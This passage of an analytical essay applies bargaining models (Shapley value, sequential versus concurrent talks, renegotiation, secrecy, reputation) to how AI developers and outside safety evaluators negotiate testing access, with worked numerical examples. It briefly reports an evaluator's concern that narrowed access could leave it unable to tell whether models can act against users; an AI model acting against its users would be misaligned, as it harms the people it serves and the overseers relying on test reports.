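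This proves that the loss has no general limit, but it needs extreme numbers. The third unit has to be worth far more than the others, and the strong partner's bargaining power has to be almost 1 (above about 0.995 in this last case). Work on a shared test suite might have such a threshold if the suite were useless until somebody paid for an expensive part of it. Most terms of testing access, such as a few more days or another set of records, look more like the smooth case.

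### Other contracts and unequal partners

The order's effect on joint value can disappear if the first contract can depend on whether the second partner signs. The first pair can then take the second partner's whole gain, so it considers all of that gain when choosing its own depth. In the example with *k* = 0.5, the joint value is 0.942 in both sequences, but the central party gets 0.759 if it starts with the weak partner and 0.274 if it starts with the strong one. The order now affects only who gains, and this effect is much larger than before.

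Marx and Shaffer, in *Rent shifting and the order of negotiations*, also find that when it is efficient to buy from both of two sellers, the buyer prefers to start with the one with less bargaining power. This conflicts with the strongest-to-weakest rule for a central party whose partners do not affect each other, probably because Marx and Shaffer's contracts allow "rent shifting", which means using the first contract to take value from the second seller. When it is efficient to buy from only one seller, they find that the buyer does at least as well by starting with the inefficient one. The Wi-Fi operator studied by Yu and colleagues, whose contracts could not shift rent, sometimes gained by leaving its backup until last.

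The result on joint value also depends on the partners being alike apart from their power. Suppose the weak partner's access helps the strong partner, with *k* = 0.5, but the strong partner's access has no effect on the weak one. Starting with the strong partner gives a joint value of 0.641, because the second pair ignores the help the weak partner's access provides when it sets that partner's depth. Starting with the weak partner gives 0.645, because the first pair takes at least 10% of that help into account. If only one developer's access produces findings useful to others, a central party that wants the highest joint value may have to start with that developer, even if it is the weaker bargainer.

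## What if deals are secret or can be reopened?

The examples so far have mostly assumed that a signed deal stays in force and that, in sequential talks, the second partner knows how the first talks ended. Both assumptions can fail for testing access, because a developer may be able to withdraw access it has granted, as Anthropic did when it barred OpenAI from its tools in 2025, and the parties often publish only some of their terms. Dropping either assumption can shrink or enlarge the effect of negotiating order.

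### When one failure reopens every deal

In Stole and Zwiebel's employment model, wages can be renegotiated until production starts. A worker who can't reach agreement leaves, and the firm can't replace that worker in time because newcomers need training. The firm then has to renegotiate with everyone who remains. Wages settle at a level where nobody would gain by reopening negotiations.

The same reasoning applies when either side can reopen an evaluator's access agreements until testing begins. In the earlier example of substitutes, access to one developer is worth 10 to the evaluator and access to both is worth 16. Each pair again splits its gain equally.

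1. If one developer leaves, the evaluator bargains anew with the other over a deal worth 10, and each gets 5.
2. If both stay and each gets *x*, the evaluator keeps 16 − 2*x*. Its gain from keeping either developer is 16 − 2*x* − 5, and that developer's gain is *x*.
3. The two gains are equal when *x* is 11 ÷ 3, or about 3.67. The evaluator keeps 8.67.

Neither developer has an advantage over the other, because each bargains as if it were the last one the evaluator needed to keep. If the two developers' access is complementary, worth 6 from one and 16 from both, the evaluator would get 3 from fresh talks with one developer. Each developer's share, *x*, equals what the evaluator gains by keeping it, so 16 − 2*x* − 3 = *x*. Each developer gets 4.33 and the evaluator gets 7.33.

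When the developers are substitutes, the evaluator gets less if deals can be reopened than it did with binding deals, which gave it 10 in concurrent talks and 9 in sequential talks. In binding sequential talks, B could raise its price if A refused, but A's price stayed the same if B refused. When deals can be reopened, either developer can ask for more if the other leaves. When the developers are complements, a departure lowers the price the remaining developer can ask, and the evaluator gets more than the 6 or 7 it got with binding deals.

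Stole and Zwiebel proved that the firm's profit is the average of what it would earn with no workers, one worker, two workers and so on up to its actual number, if it paid them their outside wage. For the evaluator, with zero, one and two signers, this gives (0 + 10 + 16) ÷ 3 = 8.67. In the binding sequential model of Gao and colleagues, the average is over every combination of signers, so 10 counts twice and the result is (0 + 10 + 10 + 16) ÷ 4 = 9.

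Because this average includes smaller workforces, a firm may hire workers it does not need. Suppose access to one developer is worth 10 and access to both is worth 9, because the second set of tests costs more than it adds. An evaluator that had signed one developer and could not add another would keep 5. If it signed both, it would keep (0 + 10 + 9) ÷ 3 = 6.33, since either could partly replace the other. The second agreement reduces the total value by 1 but lowers the first developer's price from 5 to 1.33.

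### The Shapley value

These payoffs match a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint value among any number of parties. If the parties arrive one by one and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the total, a party's Shapley value is the average amount it receives over all possible orders of arrival. The example with 10 and 16 has six such orders.

| Order of arrival | Evaluator adds | A adds | B adds |
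|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, A, B | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Evaluator, B, A | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| A, evaluator, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B, evaluator, A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| A, B, evaluator | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, evaluator | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

A developer that arrives before the evaluator adds nothing, because nobody is there yet to use its access. The orders in the table serve only to calculate the average and need not match the real sequence of talks. Since every order counts equally, two partners with the same value to the evaluator get the same payoff.

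### A queue in which the first partner gains

Stole and Zwiebel also described a game meant to produce these payoffs. The firm bargains with its workers one at a time in a fixed order. If talks with one worker break down, that worker leaves, all earlier agreements lapse, and the firm starts again with those who remain. Stole and Zwiebel stated that the outcome would be the Shapley value whatever the order. Economists built many labour-market models on this result.

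*Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* (Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio, 2018) proves that the game has a different outcome, in which workers who bargain earlier earn more. In an example with two developers and values of 10 and 16, the evaluator meets developer A first. The solution again starts from the last talks.

1. Suppose A has agreed a price of *x*. If B signs, the evaluator has 16 − *x* before it pays B. If B leaves, A's agreement lapses, and the evaluator gets 5 from fresh talks with A. The gain from signing B is therefore 11 − *x*, and B gets half of it.
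2. Each extra 1 for A reduces B's price by 0.5, so it costs the evaluator only 0.5.
3. After paying both developers, the evaluator has 5.5 − 0.5*x* more than the 5 it would have if A left. Nash's rule picks the price at which *x* × (5.5 − 0.5*x*) is largest, which is 5.5.

A gets 5.5, B gets 2.75 and the evaluator keeps 7.75. The original argument was wrong because it relied on every pair dividing its gain equally. Only the last pair does so, because a price increase there costs the evaluator exactly what the developer receives. In the first talks, an increase costs the evaluator half of what A receives, so A's gain is twice the evaluator's.

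Binding deals did not give A this advantage, because the evaluator owed A the agreed price whether or not B signed, so A's price did not affect the gain from B's deal. When deals can be reopened, the evaluator pays A's price only if B also signs, so that price does affect the gain from B's deal. Allowing deals to be reopened therefore removes one source of an order effect and introduces another. If each deal is worth 8 regardless of the other, order makes no difference with binding deals, but when deals can be reopened the first developer gets 6 and the second gets 3.

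With more partners, the first still gets half of the gain from agreeing, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The gain is the joint value minus what the central party would get with one fewer partner. The central party gets that fallback plus a share of the gain equal to the last partner's. If a third developer raised the total value from 16 to 18, the gain would be 18 − 7.75 = 10.25, where 7.75 is what the evaluator would get with two developers. The developers would get about 5.13, 2.56 and 1.28, and the evaluator would get 9.03, compared with its Shapley value of 11.

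Brügemann and colleagues relate their result to a study in which more senior workers earned more, even after accounting for how long each had worked at the firm. If firms negotiate with senior workers first, the order of bargaining could explain part of this difference. But a convincing test would need records of who bargained when, which are hard to find.

### The Rolodex game

Brügemann and colleagues then changed one rule to obtain the Shapley value. A worker who rejects the firm's counteroffer moves to the back of the queue, and the firm turns to the next worker who has no agreement yet. They called this the Rolodex game, after the rotating card file. A breakdown still removes the worker and cancels all agreements.

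In the example with 10 and 16, A can no longer hold out for 5.5, because if it rejects the evaluator's offer, B moves to the front and A signs last. The last developer to sign gets half of 11 − *x*, where *x* is the other developer's price. The evaluator can therefore offer the developer in front the price that developer would get by signing last. The two prices are equal when *x* = (11 − *x*) ÷ 2, so each developer gets 3.67.

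| Value of one deal, and of both | Fixed queue: first partner | Fixed queue: second partner | Fixed queue: central party | Rolodex: each partner | Rolodex: central party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 16 (substitutes) | 5.5 | 2.75 | 7.75 | 3.67 | 8.67 |
| 8 and 16 (independent) | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 and 16 (complements) | 6.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 4.33 | 7.33 |

Brügemann and colleagues assume that each extra worker adds less than the one before, but with two partners the same calculation also applies to deals that are independent or complementary. The central party does better in the Rolodex game in every row.

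Both games assume a very small risk that negotiations break down after each rejected offer. With a 10% risk and values of 10 and 16, the first developer in the Rolodex game would get about 4.16, the second 3.74 and the evaluator 8.10. Part of the developers' advantage over the evaluator comes from making the opening offers. The result also covers only equilibria in which the parties agree without delay. Brügemann and colleagues found that equilibria with delay exist in some cases.

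Which game fits a real negotiation depends on who controls the agenda. The negotiation is close to the Rolodex game if the evaluator can put a difficult developer aside, settle with another and come back later. The fixed queue fits better if the first developer can insist on finishing its talks before the evaluator speaks to anyone else.

### Deals that nobody can reopen

Montez (2014), in *One-to-many bargaining with indissoluble agreements*, asked when a central party would want the right to reopen its deals. In his comparison case, the central party negotiates with all its partners at the same time, and an agreed payment stands even if other talks fail. Each partner gets half of what its deal adds when all the others are in place, unless this is more than the central party would keep, in which case the two get equal amounts.

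This rule gives the usual concurrent results in the examples with 10 and 16 and with 6 and 16. The limit matters when the central party needs every partner. In the earlier example, the car manufacturer earned 1 with parts from all three suppliers and nothing otherwise, and it paid them a total of 1.5 under the standard concurrent model. In Montez's model, if talks with one supplier fail, the manufacturer earns nothing and cannot pay the other two, so its fallback is 0 rather than a debt of 1. Each supplier splits with the manufacturer what remains after the other two are paid, and all four end up with 0.25 each.

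Montez found that binding payments give the central party more than its Shapley value when its partners are substitutes and less when they are complements. If a substitute drops out, the others become more valuable and would demand more if they could reopen their deals, so the central party wants to hold them to their existing prices. If a complement drops out, the others become less valuable, so the central party wants to cut their prices. By this logic, a drug developer that needs several complementary patents should prefer short licences that it can renegotiate, while a firm hiring interchangeable workers should prefer long contracts.

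Some groups contain both complements and substitutes. Montez considers a firm that needs one white-collar worker for every blue-collar worker. If there are equal numbers of each, losing any worker leaves one of the other type idle, and the firm pays less in total when wages can be reopened. If there are more of one type, some of them can be spared, and the firm pays less when wages are fixed.

The advice about complements is less reliable if the parties bargain in a fixed queue. In the example with 6 and 16, the right to reopen deals raises the evaluator's payoff from 6 to 7.33 when the developers get equal treatment. In a fixed queue with the same right, the evaluator gets only 6.25, less than the 7 it would get from binding sequential deals. An evaluator with complementary partners might want deals it can reopen, but only if it can also stop the first developer from exploiting its place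 in the queue.

The right to reopen also affects how much a partner will invest in making its deal more valuable. In an example Montez adapts from earlier work, a tycoon needs a boat owner and a skipper for a holiday, and would also like a chef. The holiday is worth 100 with all four and 80 without the chef. The chef could raise the total to 124 by learning a new skill. If payments are fixed once agreed, the chef gets half of what cooking adds, so the skill brings the chef an extra 12. If deals can be reopened, the skill brings only 6, because the chef adds value only when arriving after the other three, which happens in a quarter of all orders. For the same reason, a developer whose access is useful but not essential may have more reason to prepare a secure testing site when its deal can't be reopened.

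### When reopening makes order irrelevant

The fixed queue also gives the Shapley value if the prices are private. Suppose B never learns A's price and has passive beliefs, so it always assumes A got 3.67. Then A can no longer pass half the cost of a price increase on to B. The evaluator and A split 16 − 3.67 − 5 = 7.33 equally, so A gets 3.67, the same as B.

This is a special case of a result in *Bilateral Bargaining with Externalities* (de Fontenay and Gans, 2014), which studies networks where parties bargain in pairs and each deal may help or harm others. Each pair chooses the terms that are best for itself and ignores the effects on everyone else, so the parties' total value can fall below the maximum. The parties then divide this total by the Myerson–Shapley value, a version of Shapley's rule for networks in which parties can cooperate only through the links between them.

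The earlier example of depth of access shows how the two steps fit together. With *k* = 0.5, concurrent talks gave a joint value of 0.889 out of a possible 1, and one deal alone was worth 0.25. If a breakdown reopens the remaining deal and all parties have equal power, each partner gets 0.255 and the central party gets (0 + 0.25 + 0.889) ÷ 3 = 0.380, compared with 0.444 under binding concurrent deals. The right to reopen changes how the joint value is divided but does not correct the shallow access.

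In the 2015 version of their paper, Brügemann and colleagues describe the game behind this result in more detail. Each party sends a separate representative to each negotiation, as in the early justifications for Nash-in-Nash, but everybody finds out if any talks break down. Brügemann and colleagues find this unconvincing for a firm that bargains with its own staff, and point out that the firm would have a reason to hide a breakdown.

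Reopening therefore makes order irrelevant only if a failed deal cancels the others, no partner can profit from its place in the queue, and there is time for new talks. Partners can't profit from their place when a rejection sends them to the back of the queue or when later partners can't see their prices. Münster and Reisinger leave renegotiation out of their model because deadlines and legal costs often rule it out in practice. A testing agreement that either side may leave at a week's notice is effectively binding if the developer releases the model in three days.

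### What the second partner knows

With binding deals, secrecy alone can make Münster and Reisinger's sequential result the same as their concurrent one. In the earlier example with bargaining powers of 0.8 and 0.4, where each signature was worth 5 to the other signer, the central party got 9.6 by starting openly with the strong partner. If the weak partner can't find out how those talks ended and expects them to succeed, the central party gets 12, as in concurrent talks. When each signature instead lowers the other signer's payoff by 5, secrecy reduces the central party's payoff from 6.4 to 4.

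Secrecy can also reduce the depth of access. Münster and Reisinger explain that a pair whose deal is unobserved can't use it to change the payment in the other deal. In the depth example with *k* = 0.5 and powers of 0.9 and 0.2, hiding the strong partner's deal from the weak partner would lower the group's joint value from 0.941 to 0.889 but raise the central party's payoff from 0.264 to 0.400.

However, the weak partner may draw conclusions from the central party's silence. If signing the strong partner makes the weak partner's deal more valuable, a central party that has succeeded would want to show the signed contract, so the weak partner may suspect that one that shows nothing has failed. Silence reveals less when the central party has promised everyone confidentiality in advance, because it would then say nothing either way.

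The sequential results can hold even when some terms are secret. With binding deals of this kind, the second pair cares how deep the first deal goes but not what it cost, because the central party can no longer recover or avoid that payment. The European Commission's vaccine purchases fit this pattern, since the Commission announced the doses but kept the specific contract terms confidential. In Stole and Zwiebel's queue, the first deal affects the second through its price, so announcing the depth of access while hiding the price would remove the effect of order there but preserve it in Münster and Reisinger's model.

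Secret terms cause a further problem when the central party can enlarge one deal at another partner's expense. In the earlier example of a supplier to two competing firms, a public commitment to sell 25 units to each secured the highest combined profit, 2,500. If each firm can see only its own contract and assumes the other is unchanged, the supplier and either firm would gain by increasing that firm's quantity. This incentive disappears only when each firm buys 33.3 units, where the combined profit is 2,222. Both firms foresee this, so neither will pay the supplier for a promise to limit sales to the other that it can't check.

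That calculation relies on passive beliefs. In *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities*, Segal and Whinston (2003) looked for results that do not depend on what partners believe about contracts they can't see. They let the central party offer a menu of contracts from which it will choose later, and showed that this limits the possible outcomes of a wide range of bargaining procedures. Under suitable conditions, the outcome approaches that of a competitive market as the number of partners grows.

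### Keeping the order secret

A central party may also conceal which partner it approached first. *Fooling All of the People Some of the Time* (Noe and Wang, 2004) studies a buyer who needs goods from several sellers and can choose the order in which to negotiate with them. If the goods are strong complements and the order is confidential, the buyer can do better by choosing the order at random than by following a predictable or public one.

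Suppose, for example, that an evaluator needs access to both A and B for a comparison worth 16, and access to only one is worth nothing. Deals are binding, and in each negotiation one side is chosen at random, with equal odds, to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

If the order is public, the second developer knows that the evaluator has already paid the first and now stands to gain 16, so it asks for all of it when it makes the offer and gets 8 on average. The first developer can ask for no more than the remaining 8, so it gets 4 on average, and the evaluator also gets 4.

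Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin to choose the order and keeps the result secret. A developer that asks for 16 will succeed only if it happens to be second, so the demand is worth 8 on average. If it asks for 10.67, the evaluator will accept in either position, because an evaluator that pays 10.67 to the first developer expects to pay the second 5.33, which uses up exactly 16. Both developers therefore ask for 10.67 when they have the chance. Each developer gets 5.33 on average, and so does the evaluator, compared with the 4 it gets when the order is public.

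The lower demand remains the better choice even if the coin is biased, as long as neither developer thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of being second. In Noe and Wang's more general analysis, the amount of uncertainty that is best for the buyer is smaller when the sellers together have more bargaining power.

Secrecy is less useful when the goods are substitutes. Krasteva and Yildirim (2012), in *On the role of confidentiality and deadlines in bilateral negotiations*, consider a buyer who visits two sellers in turn and can keep its past dealings private. The buyer never does worse with private talks, but if the goods are substitutes, privacy is valuable only when price offers expire quickly. With longer deadlines, the buyer can hold one offer while it collects the other and make the sellers compete directly. If the goods are complements, they find that privacy is more likely to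 help when the sellers have high bargaining power, their offers have short deadlines or the goods are only weak complements. Sellers then have to worry that their separate prices will add up to more than the buyer can pay.

Confidentiality can matter in concurrent talks too. *Confidentiality and Competition in Concurrent Bargaining* (Lee, 2022) models several buyers competing to trade with a seller that knows more than they do. If the seller keeps past offers confidential, a buyer can learn something from its own offers that its rivals don't know. Buyers may then risk early losses to gain this advantage, which can benefit the seller. An AI developer also knows more about its models than evaluators do, but the result may not apply because evaluators seldom bid against one another for exclusive access.

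### One reputation in several negotiations

The models above assume that everyone knows how the central party values each deal and how it will bargain. In practice, partners may be unsure whether it will ever compromise, and they can learn about this from its other negotiations. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) study a central party in separate disputes with two partners. Each side demands a fixed larger share, and a dispute ends when one side gives way. Each party is either flexible or committed, and a committed party never gives way. The central party is the same type in both disputes, and everyone sees who gives way. The payoffs from the two disputes add up, so the earlier reasons for an effect of order don't apply, and any link between the disputes comes from what the partners learn.

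In a single dispute, a reputation for toughness helps. Suppose 10 is at stake, and the side that gives way gets 4 while the other gets 6. If the central party has a 20% chance of being committed to never giving way, and its partner only a 10% chance, the partner gives way immediately with probability 1 − 10/20, or 50%. A flexible central party then expects 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, and a flexible partner expects 4. If the partner does not give way immediately, the chance that it is committed rises to 20%. The two sides then wait with equal reputations, each becoming more convinced that the other will never give way.

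Two simultaneous disputes work the same way as long as the central party starts with a reputation at least as strong as each partner's. The outcome changes when one partner has the strongest reputation of the three, because that partner can wait while the central party deals with the weaker one. If the central party gives way to the weaker partner, it reveals that it is flexible, and the strong partner will no longer concede. The central party therefore loses more by giving way than it would in an isolated dispute. The weaker partner has to concede at a faster rate than it otherwise would to keep the central party willing to wait.

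This faster rate helps the weaker partner. Because others expect it to concede sooner, they conclude more quickly that it is committed if it holds out. The weaker partner therefore becomes less likely to concede at the start, and the central party may have to do so instead. If the central party's initial reputation lies between those of its partners, it does worse than in two isolated disputes. The stronger partner also loses, while the weaker one gains, especially if the central party has more at stake in the other dispute. If the central party has the weakest reputation of all, its total payoff is unchanged, but the weaker partner still gains at the stronger one's expense. The central party's loss persists even when the chance that anyone is committed becomes tiny, provided the relative reputations stay the same.

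Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also consider sequential disputes, in which the central party finishes with one partner before it turns to the other. If it gives way in the first dispute, it enters the second with no reputation for toughness, so the prospect of the second dispute affects how it behaves in the first. Even if all three parties start with equal reputations, the central party and its first partner may concede at different rates, and the central party may have to give way immediately with some probability. Similarly, a developer that tells every evaluator it will never share its models' raw reasoning can't make an exception for the first without weakening its position with the rest.

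The problem remains even if nobody reveals who conceded. In another version of the model, the remaining partner learns only that the other dispute has ended and when. It knows that the central party may have conceded, so the agreement makes the central party look more flexible. This can push the central party into conceding at once in the remaining dispute. Announcing a testing agreement without its terms could therefore still weaken a developer in its next negotiation.

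## Do talks about testing access fit the assumptions of the models?

Most of the models describe one central party that bargains with several partners, can exchange payments with them and knows what every deal is worth. Talks about testing access usually have a central party, but evaluators restrict the payments they accept, and the developer knows far more than the tester about what a deal would reveal.

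### Who bargains with whom

A developer that recruits several evaluators fits the role of central party well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by 15 October 2026 the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. If METR's terms were firm by then, Hugging Face was bargaining after METR, and it could read about METR's access on Anthropic's website.

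Evaluators want developers to deal with several organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators, asks each company to embed more than one organisation, with different kinds of expertise.

The simplest models also assume that a partner has no other deals to consider, whereas METR deals with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each of them deals with other evaluators. This may matter less than it seems. In the earlier example, access to one developer was worth 10 to an evaluator and access to both was worth 16. Suppose that each developer must now turn away another evaluator whose work would have been worth 2 to it. With equal bargaining power, the central evaluator gets 8 in concurrent talks and 7 in sequential talks, down from 10 and 9. The order still makes a difference of 1, because each developer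 gives up 2 by signing, whether or not the other signs.

Talks between rivals fit the assumptions less well. When OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, they form a single pair, so there is no order of partners to choose. If Google DeepMind joined them, there would be three pairs, which could bargain in six sequences, and no single company would control the sequence. Advice to a central party on whom to approach first would then be of little use, and de Fontenay and Gans's model of bargaining in networks would be a better guide.

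### What the parties can pay with

Money in testing deals mostly goes from developers to testers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by subsidizing their use of its models, though some decline, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company never makes payment depend on the results. The AI Evaluator Forum also rejects rewards that depend on findings, and would bar evaluators from doing other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially.

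A ban on paying for good results is consistent with the models, because their payments depend on the access the parties agree to, not on what the tester finds. Limits on taking any money are a bigger problem for the models. An evaluator that charges a fee can accept a lower one in exchange for deeper access, but an evaluator that refuses payment to protect its independence cannot. Transluce, for example, takes no fee from OpenAI.

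A developer could also pay an evaluator to accept shallower access. In the models, this is an ordinary transfer that leaves both sides better off. In a safety test, it would look like a bribe and would harm the governments and customers who rely on the report.

Publication rights can partly replace money. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute gave developers a range of publication arrangements to choose from, ranging from letting evaluators publish without approval once the model is out to having the company review the report and publish it itself. Sample clauses that OpenAI released from its contracts require testers to get its written approval before publishing, and they treat anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. A tester might accept such restrictions in return for deeper access, but the public would then learn less.

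Rivals can also compensate each other with reciprocal access, and a developer can reward an evaluator with the prospect of future access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, cannot stop developers from using future access as leverage. His example is an evaluator who fears he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing. This kind of reward transfers value without any payment, but the evaluator can't force the developer to deliver it.

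### When access is the only currency

If the parties have nothing else to trade, the order of talks can change the access itself. Suppose an evaluator negotiates with two developers but wants to study one model closely, so only the better of its two access deals is useful. Each developer can grant up to 10 weeks. A deal for *x* weeks is worth *x* to the evaluator and 10 − *x* to the developer, which gains 10 from being able to announce an outside test and loses 1 for each week. Nobody gains anything without a deal.

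Under Nash's rule, the two sides agree on the number of weeks that maximizes the product of their gains. With one developer, the product is *x*(10 − *x*), which is highest at 5 weeks. When two developers negotiate in sequence, the solution again starts from the last talks.

1. If the first developer has granted *a* weeks, a second deal of *x* weeks improves the evaluator's position by *x* − *a* and gives the second developer 10 − *x*. The product is highest halfway between *a* and 10.
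2. If the first developer has refused, the second grants 5 weeks.
3. A first deal of *a* weeks therefore raises what the evaluator ends up with from 5 to (10 + *a*) ÷ 2, a gain of *a* ÷ 2. The first developer gains 10 − *a*. The product of these gains is highest when *a* is 5.

The first developer grants 5 weeks and the second 7.5. The evaluator never uses the first 5 weeks, but having them lets it hold out for more from the second developer.

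In concurrent talks, each pair takes the other deal as given and settles halfway between that deal and 10 weeks. If each pair expects the other to agree on 5 weeks, both agree on 7.5. If they expect 7.5, they agree on 8.75, and so on. The terms match what everyone expected only at 10 weeks.

| Procedure | Weeks granted | Weeks the evaluator can use | Developers' payoffs | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
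| One at a time | 5, then 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 and 2.5 | 15 |
| At once | 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 10 |

Concurrent talks give the evaluator more access but lower the joint value, because they waste 10 weeks on a deal the evaluator can't use, compared with 5 in sequential talks. A version with payments gives the evaluator the same payoffs. The evaluator gets 7.5 from sequential talks and 10 from concurrent talks if access costs the developers nothing, one developer's access is worth 10, and the other's adds nothing. But in the version with payments, the order changes only the payments.

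The 10 weeks are a limiting case, since a developer that gains nothing by signing has no reason to sign. Concurrent talks would more plausibly move the terms part of the way there. Weeks are at least a realistic unit for measuring access. When the Future of Life Institute asked about the longest continuous access an outsider had received before a release, one developer answered more than three weeks and another more than two.

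But each extra week of access may not be equally useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, so more weeks at the end would not have helped. If access is worth little until it reaches some depth, the order of negotiations could matter much more than in the smooth examples, because one procedure might reach that depth when another did not.

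### Who has the bargaining power

Developers control access to the unreleased models that evaluators need. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research said in December 2026 that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot, and that this could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. An evaluator that walks away from such talks has no unreleased model to study, while the developer can approach another evaluator.

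But developers need evaluators whom other people trust. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and were trying to reassure governments about risk while convincing investors that they would keep growing. Trusted evaluators are scarce, and people disagree about who they are. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. The White House accord's 31 December deadline adds pressure on any signatory that still has no auditor. In the models, the deadline lowers that company's disagreement payoff, not its bargaining power, but either change would give the auditor better terms.

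On balance, developers seem to have more bargaining power, since they decide what each tester sees. If so, the order of talks should matter more when an evaluator is the central party. Suppose developers can claim 80% of the gain in any deal and evaluators 20%, and the parties can pay each other. In the example with 10 and 16, the central party gains 4 times the square of a partner's share by choosing concurrent talks. An evaluator that negotiates with two developers gains 4 × 0.8² = 2.56, while a developer that negotiates with two evaluators, with the same values, gains 4 × 0.2² = 0.16.

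The analysis so far treats developers and evaluators as separate. Bak-Coleman (2026) disputes this in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, pointing to funders and former staff who link evaluators to the AI industry. Some evaluators are also linked to each other. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Such links do not prove that anyone softened a finding or shared a negotiating position. But an evaluator whose staff hope to work for the developer has less reason to bargain hard, and evaluators who talk to one another may know more about parallel negotiations than the standard concurrent model assumes.

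### Do other developers gain or lose?

There is a good case that one developer's testing deal helps the others. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that developers who test together can find dangerous behaviour that each would miss alone, and that sharing incident reports saves others from repeating mistakes. OpenAI expects outside assessments to benefit the wider field. Results also become easier to interpret when several developers allow the same tests. Rivals already share some safety information. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which outsiders copy a model by training on its outputs.

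The case for harm rests on competition. Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting for a "safety crown", and a developer gets less credit for thorough testing if its rivals have it too. Anthropic warns that some of what its evaluators see, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. If an evaluator carries a method from one developer to another, the leak hurts the first and helps the second. A damaging report may also help a rival by sending it customers, or hurt it by making customers suspect that its model has the same weakness.

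A developer that refuses testing may also look careless when its rivals accept. As in Münster and Reisinger's extended model, the order depends on how a deal's effect on other developers differs between those that have signed and those that have not. The table applies their yes-or-no model with payments, taking an evaluator as the central party.

| What one developer's deal does to another | If the other has signed | If it has not | Better for the evaluator |
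|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it results to compare with its own | Helps | No effect | At once |
| Produces public findings that anyone can use | Helps | Helps equally | No difference |
| Reduces its credit for being well tested | Harms | No effect | One at a time |
| Makes an untested developer look careless | No effect | Harms | At once |

Several of these effects can occur together. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a developer that signs alone. If both developers sign, each loses 3 in credit, but a developer that refuses while its rival signs loses 5. Each deal therefore harms the other developer, but signing reduces that harm by 2. If the strong developer can claim 80% of the gain from its deal and the weak one 40%, the evaluator gets 9.6 in concurrent talks, 9.44 if it starts with the weak developer and 8.64 if it starts with the strong one. The evaluator should therefore negotiate as if the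 deals helped each other.

Some lobbying in 2026 suggests that developers dislike being the only ones under review. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed the Trump administration to make government model reviews cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. Some rivals wanted the government to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable. This is evidence that a review of one developer can help another, partly because it may slow a rival down. The lobbying concerned government reviews rather than negotiated access, so it is only a rough guide.

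The harm from looking careless is probably the strongest of these effects for the six signatories of the White House accord. All have publicly promised to hire auditors, so one that did not would stand out. If so, an evaluator seeking access to several of them would do better to hold the talks concurrently. For a developer outside the accord, the lost credit or the leaks could easily matter more.

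### What each side knows

The sequential models usually let the second partner see at least part of the first deal. OpenAI's sample clauses treat the terms of the agreement as confidential, which would make sequential talks more like concurrent ones. More recent practice is more open. The AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators to disclose the nature of their access and the broader terms, and Transluce plans to document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1. Terms may also change after signing, but without the equal say for both sides that the models of reopening assume. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

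A more serious mismatch with the models is that developers know what their own records contain and evaluators do not. Anthropic gives closing this information gap as a reason for embedding evaluators. Münster and Reisinger note that when the parties have different information, bargaining power may affect the outcome of a single negotiation, not just how the parties divide the gain.

Suppose deep access to each of two similar developers is worth 10 to an evaluator. Giving access costs both developers 2 or both 8, with equal odds, and only they know which. The evaluator makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. If it offers 2 to both at once, both accept when the cost is low and refuse when it is high, so its average gain is half of 16, or 8. If it offers 8 to both, they always accept, but it gains only 4. The evaluator therefore does better by offering 2, which leads to no deal half the time, even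 though both deals are worth making.

If the evaluator bargains in sequence, it can offer 2 to the first developer and learn from the answer. If the first developer accepts, the evaluator offers 2 to the second as well and gains 16 in total. If the first refuses, the evaluator offers 8 to the second and gains 2. Its average gain is now 9, so learning gives it a reason to bargain in sequence even when the deals have no other connection. This depends on the first developer answering truthfully, and a developer that expects to negotiate again next year has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

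### Competition law

Rivals who negotiate together face legal limits that mostly do not apply when a developer negotiates with a non-profit evaluator. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as price fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. An agreement to test each other's models does not by itself limit what anyone sells, so it should be easier to defend than a joint pause in development.

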